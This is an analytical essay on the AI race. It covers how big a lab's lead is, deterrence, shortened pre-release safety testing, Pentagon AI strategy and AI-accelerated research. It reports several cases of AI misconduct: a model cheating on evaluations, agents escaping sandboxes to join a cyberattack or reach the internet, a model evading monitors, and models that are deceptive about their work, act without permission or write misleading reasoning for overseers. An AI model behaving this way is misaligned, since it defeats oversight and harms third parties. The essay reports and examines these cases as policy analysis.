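The same method can compare two American labs, or closed models with open ones, whose weights anyone can download. An analyst takes the follower's best model, finds the date when the leader first had one as good, and counts the months since. These comparisons usually cover only released models, so they can understate the lead of a lab that keeps a better one for internal use. The analyst also assumes that both sides improve at the same speed. If AI speeds up the leader's research so that its models' task length doubles every 3 months while the follower's doubles every 3.6, the ratio between the two task lengths will grow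 by about 60% in a year.

A lead of a few months matters most when it lets the leader's model do a task that the rival's model usually fails, and when the advantage lasts after the rival catches up. A developer's power does not double when its model can handle tasks twice as long. If breaking into a particular network takes a skilled person 24 hours, a model that can manage 32-hour tasks may succeed where one that can manage 16-hour tasks usually fails. If the job takes only 5 hours, both models can probably do it, so the lead adds little.

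### Could a short lead be decisive?

A government's strongest reason to hurry is the belief that a short lead could bring lasting dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang take this possibility seriously in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They warn that AI could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of war between great powers, and they expect rivals to sabotage any aggressive bid for AI dominance.

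James Fearon, who analysed the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would give a state a decisive advantage. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, he argues that an AI-driven economic boom would not overcome nuclear deterrence, because a state with even a modest nuclear force can destroy some of an invader's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it.

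To escape this threat, a state with AGI would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or build a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks neither is likely. An attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at the same time, and could never rehearse the whole operation. If such an attack had 1,000 independent steps that each worked 99.9% of the time, all 1,000 would work only 37% of the time. A more intelligent computer could plan the attack better but could not run the trials needed to be confident in it.

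The rival could also respond by adding decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or hiding small nuclear devices inside the attacker's territory. Fearon notes that worries about American missile defence already seem to have encouraged Russia to develop a nuclear-powered torpedo. New weapons also take time to build. However good its design, a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other, so a lead of a few months could run out before the first swarm was ready.

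Fearon allows that some advantages could be large. A state with much better targeting might seize territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or territory that a nuclear state does not consider vital. China, for example, might use such targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If only one side could find and remove hostile software from its own systems while disabling its enemy's military communications, that side might gain a great deal in the short run, though Fearon is unsure whether this is realistic.

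His strongest argument concerns conquest and coercion between nuclear powers. It applies less to cyber operations, control of markets or using AI to speed up AI research, which are more likely reasons for a lab to hurry. A three-month lead might still be valuable for any of these. But a lab that justifies skipping tests by claiming that a rival would otherwise gain permanent control of its country needs to explain how the rival would overcome nuclear deterrence.

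Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the strategic situation, which can differ from reality. A government might act against a rival because it wrongly believed the rival was about to disarm it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead. Each could then expect to win a confrontation.

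### When a government might attack an AI project

A government that fears a rival's AI could try to destroy it. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI. They judge that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms, but find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

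The effect of a shift in power depends on four factors, according to a later version of the study quoted by Clark (2025) in the newsletter *Import AI 430*: the kind of shift leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The danger is greatest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first state to get it will keep them.

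A state that is behind has less reason to attack if AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, because it has time to catch up, or if its rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with the only AGI might expect to suffer less if it attacked. This may be one reason Burdette and Demelash consider the leader more likely to use force. The leader would still be relying on a new and perhaps untested system to judge the odds.

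Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Officials need to understand how powerful AI may become, but those who are fully convinced of this may be more willing to use force. Warnings about closing windows pose the same dilemma. A company that tells its government that the next year will decide the contest may get more support for export controls but also make an attack look more reasonable.

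Hendrycks and colleagues worry that states that are behind may sabotage the leader. They propose a form of deterrence based on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If the threat works, a state has less to gain from racing ahead, because a rival would disable its project before it could dominate. Developers would then also have less reason to skip tests in pursuit of a decisive advantage.

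The threat of sabotage could have the opposite effect once a powerful model exists. Its owner might expect an attack within weeks and use the model first, even if testing is unfinished. Exposed bombers once created the same kind of "use it or lose it" pressure. The study that Clark quotes recommends spreading AI development across hardened data centres, so that no single attack could stop it. That would reduce the pressure on the owner but weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on.

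According to Mueller, a state can try to prevent such attacks by protecting its facilities, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring its rivals, for instance by sharing technology. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. A later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), argues that the United States should put avoiding a strategic disaster ahead of winning the race. It recommends making the US AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A government that could survive coming second would have less reason to rush an untested model into use.

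Whether China would consider an attack depends partly on what it knows and believes about American progress. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects China to follow American AI projects closely, helped by espionage that US labs probably cannot stop. It reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models will lead to superintelligence. While that scepticism lasts, Chinese leaders have less reason to see an American lead as a threat to their country's survival.

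## How AI companies have shortened, kept or extended their tests

Outsiders can often find out how long an AI company let people test a model, though the company's fear of losing its lead is hard to observe. For most major models, the company publishes a system card describing its tests and their results, and outside evaluators publish their own reports. Some evaluators have had only a few days to test a model. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held models back for safety reasons, and OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced ones.

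### What a frontier evaluation needs

The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. AEF-1, an evaluation standard from the same year, says that substantially novel systems often need this much time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, quotes both documents and lists how long outside evaluators have had in practice.

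Evaluators also need a nearly finished model, since further training can make their results out of date. METR spent seven days testing GPT-4.5 in early 2025, but it was working with an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training.

METR (2026) had much better access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR still could not get a reliable measurement, because Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

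METR estimated that Sol could complete tasks of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the attempts with cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR relied instead on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to conclude that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. Evaluators could try to redesign the tasks, but a fixed launch date may not leave enough time.

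Outside evaluators have little power to get more time. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but relies on companies for early access, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report on Sol. METR writes that this review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

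The tests also need a secure place to run, because a badly secured test can cause the harm that testers are looking for. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, a closed test environment, in July 2026, and that hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Outside testers' time is probably the easiest part to cut. A company's own staff can test a model throughout its development, but outsiders usually get it near the end. If training runs late and the launch date stays the same, outsiders lose the most time, and they are likely to drop new experiments before existing tests. A company can also postpone its written safety report, because it can launch a model without one.

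### Testing from 2022 to 2025

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before it released the model. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week, and had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It had launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference.

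The GPT-4o system card describes a longer process, in which outside testers had access to various versions from early March until late June, including about two and a half months before the launch. Both accounts can be true, because a company can spend months on general testing and still rush the tests for the most serious risks.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to evaluate its o3 model, and that people familiar with the tests blamed competition. OpenAI answered that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. METR had longer, but described its work on o3 as lasting "only three weeks".

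System cards and evaluators' reports give these periods for outside testing:

| Release | Model | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | OpenAI o1-preview | METR | 6 days |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | Mostly a single week |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks |
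| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | Less than a week |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI | 8 days |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 3 working days |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days to three weeks within a year, then fell to two weeks. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days in less than three months. None of these evaluations lasted 20 business days, although METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release. The record is too incomplete to show an industry-wide trend, because companies often do not publish how long outside evaluators had. The record also does not cover the companies' own testing.

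Some wiki pages state that testing time has fallen by 40–60% across the industry and attribute the figure to RAND, but they do not identify an original study, so the figure is too poorly sourced to rely on.

Rival companies often release models close together. In November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 on the 18th, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 19th, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on the 24th. METR had received the OpenAI model on the 4th, and AISI had started testing the Anthropic model on the 13th. Both dates came before Google's launch, so the launch cannot explain why those tests started so late, though OpenAI and Anthropic may have planned around a launch they expected.

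AI companies have published some safety reports late and others not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later. A company that publishes no report may still have run the tests, but outsiders cannot check.

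OpenAI also indefinitely postponed the launch of a model with downloadable weights that summer to run more safety tests, as OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records. It released the model in August. Sam Altman, its chief executive, pointed out that the company could not take the weights back once they were public. A company that can withdraw or patch a model after launch has less reason to wait.

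### Reduced access in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, after giving AISI three working days with it. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had a week. Apollo Research, a safety lab, received its first copy on 24 January and a second two days later. According to the system card, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

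This is the clearest documented case of a lack of time preventing an outside assessment. OpenAI released a competing model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on the same day that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The companies may have been racing to launch, but Anthropic could also have chosen the date for other commercial reasons.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview the same month, so OpenAI had a reason to hurry. But eight days may have been enough if SecureBio was repeating tests it had already developed.

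Anthropic later declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in the British government and at AISI, which had worked with Anthropic before.

Mythos 5.1 did have some outside testing. According to Anthropic's system card, an external partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, on 3 September. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid a delay, or it may have thought the update was too small to need another full round of tests.

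The second reason would be weak, because OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was also a small update by its version number, and OpenAI found that it behaved worse than its predecessor.

### Launches that companies delayed or dropped

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April because the model's capabilities had increased so much. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, which it says has the same underlying model as the more restricted Mythos 5. The public waited about two months for a model of this class, while Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview for cyber defence. The company could therefore benefit from its lead without a general release.

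The next delay came from the US government. In June, after officials raised concerns about cybersecurity, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives the date for the wider launch as 9 July, about two weeks later.

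On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the company's Critical level of cyber capability. A model at this level can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI expanded its testing of Astra's safeguards and tightened security. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading AI lab committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

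OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company initially restricted internal use of Astra after the mandatory alignment tests. The card also reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers instructed it to. OpenAI released it anyway, noting that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety limits overall.

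OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that the company had reached AGI and that GPT-6 Astra might be the model that did it, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable. On 22 September it corrected results from a health test that it had set up wrongly. The correction shows that the evaluation still contained errors at launch, though it did not concern Astra's most dangerous abilities.

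Later that month OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

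OpenAI announced that it would delay its latest model on 28 September, one day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The timing gave the company a chance to look responsible, but researchers had found specific faults in the model.

Several outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that tests of a single agent cannot always predict how a group of agents will behave. Testing groups as well would add to the work a company must complete before launch.

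### OpenAI's two pauses

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also slowed its training of new models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

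OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. Under the new procedures, staff must pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026). Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not pass this on to customers.

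OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not follow. It argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had therefore given up some of its time without any promise that Anthropic would do the same.

The new security failed on 20 September, when an agent in a test that should have had no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models, which halted their evaluations as well as their training. It promised to resume only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and attacked its own system to look for others.

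The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved this work into offline environments and used its strongest models to search for ways out. The models found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

OpenAI decided for itself that its defences were ready. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified this by late October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

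OpenAI also kept launching products during the second pause, which slowed work on its next models much more than it slowed sales. The company added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card on 22 September. On 29 September it launched dots, a set of always-on agents that ran on the version of Astra already on sale.

### What staff say about unreleased models

By November, concern had shifted to unreleased models that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered too unsafe to sell. Sources told Mills that some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

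According to these sources, the models are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, running the same tests for more weeks may not be enough, because a model could pass by concealing what it would do after release.

Employees also said they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought their leaders were out of touch with how severe the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It added that it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and cited a recent delay to training.

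The sources are anonymous and describe what they fear executives will do, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The article does not identify a particular test that either company skipped. It does show that neither company had released everything it could build, even though both had rivals close behind.

### Why tests became shorter or longer

The evidence for commercial deadlines is strongest for GPT-4o, because OpenAI planned a launch party before it had the test results. The Financial Times's sources blamed competition for the short tests of o3, which could mean competition for customers, fear of permanently losing a lead, or both. There is no evidence in these cases that a manager named a date after which the company would permanently lose an advantage.

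Automation can explain part of the change. Automated tests can cover in days what once took people weeks, so a shorter test is not always a worse one. But automation did not solve METR's problem with Sol, where the result depended on how people chose to treat the cheating. It also did not help Apollo, which would have had to develop new experiments.

OpenAI said it published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it considered the model lower-risk. Lower perceived risk may also explain why some minor updates were tested only briefly. It is a poor explanation for Opus 4.6, because Apollo thought it needed more experiments before it could give a formal assessment.

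OpenAI's pauses are the best evidence against a simple version of the window theory. Together they lasted about 25 days, more than a quarter of a three-month lead. A company convinced that its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage would have found it hard to give up that much time unilaterally. Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence, because it mainly cost OpenAI sales, and the company planned to work on safer and more capable successors instead.

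OpenAI felt competitive pressure over its pause. In a December post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind. The company was promoting shared rules at the time, so it had a reason to stress this disadvantage.

Legal and political risk may also have made the pauses easier to accept. Some of the attacks by OpenAI's agents had affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Carrying on as before could have brought lawsuits or government restrictions, which might have been worse than losing a few weeks of training.

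These cases cannot show how often companies shorten their tests, because companies announce their pauses, while rushed tests usually become known through leaks or a few lines in a system card. The cases do suggest that incidents and test results can make a company stop or change its plans. OpenAI paused training only after its agents had escaped and acted on the internet. It changed its plans for Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, before it had released either model to the public.

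## Using new models early in military work and AI research

A delay in using a new model may hurt military planners and AI research teams more than it hurts a company selling a chatbot, because much of the model's value to them depends on rivals not having one as good. A plan to blind an enemy's radar is worth much less once the enemy has a model that can predict the plan.

These users also work in secret. Customers complain about faulty products, but few outsiders see an army's classified systems or a lab's unreleased models, so an official who cuts tests short is unlikely to face criticism. Officials still have reason to be careful, since a commander whose planning system fails can lose an operation and the people in it, but they feel the delay from testing immediately, while the failure may never happen.

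### The Pentagon's case for speed

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war (the Trump administration's title for the secretary of defense), signed an AI strategy for the armed forces. In the memo (Department of War, 2026), he calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and tells officials that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

Hegseth does not define alignment. He may mean that a model might not behave as intended, or only that different offices might not agree. His other instructions affect testing more directly:

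- The department should be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when they choose a model.
- Officials must eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation. This could mean obstacles to testing, but Hegseth ends the list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so he seems to count testing rules among the obstacles.
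- A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute.
- Officials must approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war".

Three days later, Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX that the department now treated barriers in areas such as testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

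Thirty days is a short time for a full evaluation. The European code of practice suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most tests of systemic risk. If the department began such a test on the day of a model's release, it would have about two days left to install the model. It could start sooner if the company gave it early access, or it could rely on the company's own tests, but those will not have used the military's data and tools.

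The military has a good argument for replacing models faster than it used to. Hegseth objects to working with models that are "months or years old", and at the rate of progress METR measured, the newest models can handle tasks about ten times as long as year-old ones can. He also expects the armed forces to learn from use, by gathering feedback within days and sending out updates faster than an enemy can adapt.

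The same figures are a much weaker reason to cut the last month of delay, because a one-month-old model is behind the newest by a factor of only about 1.2. Most of the gain comes from ending delays of a year or more, and the department could do that and still leave several weeks for tests.

The 30 days also begin with a model's public release, when rivals may be able to use it too. Any advantage must then come from using the model better than they do, and Hegseth describes the American lead as one in "integrating this technology". That lead depends on training, data and trust in the system, so a month of testing may reduce it only slightly.

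The Department of War's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, has ordered it to match the speed of the private AI sector, according to the department's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*. If a company shortens its tests to launch before a competitor, the military's 30 days start sooner, when less is known about the model.

Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, criticise the strategy in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*. They object that Hegseth gives no detailed guidance on how to obey the laws of war, leave time for congressional oversight or coordinate with allies. They also say the department will measure success by how fast it adopts technology, not by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asks for measures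 of "mission impact", but he does not ask for a measure of how often a system fails.

Abou-Elias and Hartung also point to earlier technology that disappointed the military. In the 1991 Gulf War, officials and contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Congress's auditors later found that American forces dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target they destroyed.

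Hegseth's general rule is hard to defend for such a wide range of uses. One of his projects gives AI models to three million staff, while another develops agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution" (finding and attacking targets). A mistake in choosing a target does far more harm than a mistake in an office memo, so the balance between speed and testing should differ too.

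### What has changed since January

The department has carried out the office part of the strategy quickly. Its website for AI tools, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and Hegseth announced in January that the site would also offer xAI's Grok. According to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, Michael said the number of users had grown from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million in June, out of a workforce of about 3.5 million.

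Much of this work has little to do with a strategic window. Michael said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 (Fortune, 2026), but no rival gains an advantage if the department tests the tool for another month first.

The department's under secretary for research and engineering is responsible both for delivering AI and for waiving requirements that delay it. The under secretary runs the Barrier Removal Board, and in 2025 the department moved its main AI office under the same official. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the AI office, told Federal News Network for *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had helped the office move much more quickly.

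Oversight has had fewer resources. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. That was a month after Hegseth's memo, so the shortage probably began before it.

The department has written new procedures as well as removing old ones. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on developing software with AI took effect on 8 September. In October the army launched Project Gatekeeper to approve vendors' software faster. It plans to add frontier models to the project's security testing, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). Automating a test is safer than waiving it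 to save time, as long as the models find the flaws human testers would have found.

The department does not appear to have published which requirements its board has waived or how often it meets the 30-day target. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether it has skipped tests or only cut paperwork.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In his memo, Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave it 180 days to make its contracts for AI services permit "any lawful use".

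Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. In February the Pentagon gave the company an ultimatum, which Grantham-Philips (2026) explains in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can shut a company out of defence work.

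Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

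On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported a rehearing and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The dispute was about how the military may use a model, not whether anyone had tested it. But limits on use can also protect against gaps in testing. A developer that has never tested its model for choosing targets can forbid that use until it has. If the contract allows any lawful use, the military's own tests are the only protection left, and Hegseth wants those tests done faster.

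The government has a reasonable concern too, because an army cannot depend on a supplier that might change or withdraw a model during an operation. But a supplier sometimes needs to do that, for example when it finds a dangerous fault after delivery. If suppliers fear that the government will treat their ability to change or withdraw models as a security risk, they may be slower to report faults or may give up the ability to fix them.

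### How much a lab loses by waiting

In AI research, a lab that uses its newest model to help build the next one can extend its lead while safety tests are still running. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that this is Anthropic's core business plan. He reads the prospectus to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself. Companies have legal reasons to describe bad outcomes in a prospectus, so the document may make this risk sound greater than managers believe it is.

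The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up a lab's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

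Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main estimate of the speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement is 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

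METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and finds no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up on messier work could be smaller.

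Suppose a rival makes one month of progress each month. If a lab keeps a new model out of its research until the tests are done, the lead it forgoes is:

months of testing × (research speed with the new model − research speed without it)

The table shows the loss from two months of tests. The speeds are illustrative, though 1.4, 1.9 and 2.9 come from METR's range.

| Speed without the new model | Speed with the new model | Lead forgone |
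|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 months |
| 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 months |
| 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.6 months |
| 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 months |

In the first two rows, the lab has no AI help during the tests. In practice it would keep using its previous model, which already provides much of the speed-up, so the third row is probably closer to a normal upgrade. The lab in that row could make up the missing work in about eight days once it started using the new model. If the rival's research were also running at 1.9, the loss would be only about ten days of the rival's progress.

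The fourth row is more worrying because the pressure to skip tests is greatest for the models that most need testing. When a new model is much better than the last one, the lab loses more by waiting, and the model is also more likely to have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before.

Lab staff may also overestimate how much they lose by waiting. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers' own speed has to rise much more than the overall pace of progress, because AI improves through both better methods and more computing power. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.

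Researchers need computing power for their experiments as well. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, so that the pace of new methods depends on:

√(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the pace then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raises the estimate for tripling to about ten times because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

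By Cotra's reasoning, someone who feels 12 times as productive with AI could easily overestimate how much two months without the newest model would hurt the company, because most of that gain never reaches the finished product and the older model would still provide much of it. The figure of 12 may also be too high. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and warned that such answers are hard to calibrate.

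### What outsiders can check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be true, but it means a lab has more reason to hide how AI helps its research when that help is large, so outsiders know less about internal deployment as it becomes more important.

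Released models show only part of a lab's progress. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Anthropic has a safety threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra explains that the company considers it met when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) covers the company's November statements.

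| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI makes research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | Private version | The central estimate is just below 2, but it is "plausible" that the true figure is higher |
| Early November | Share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
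| 10 November | Amended prospectus | The company has met it, because of what it expects from future models |

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about the company's overall progress. The August reports are harder to defend. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

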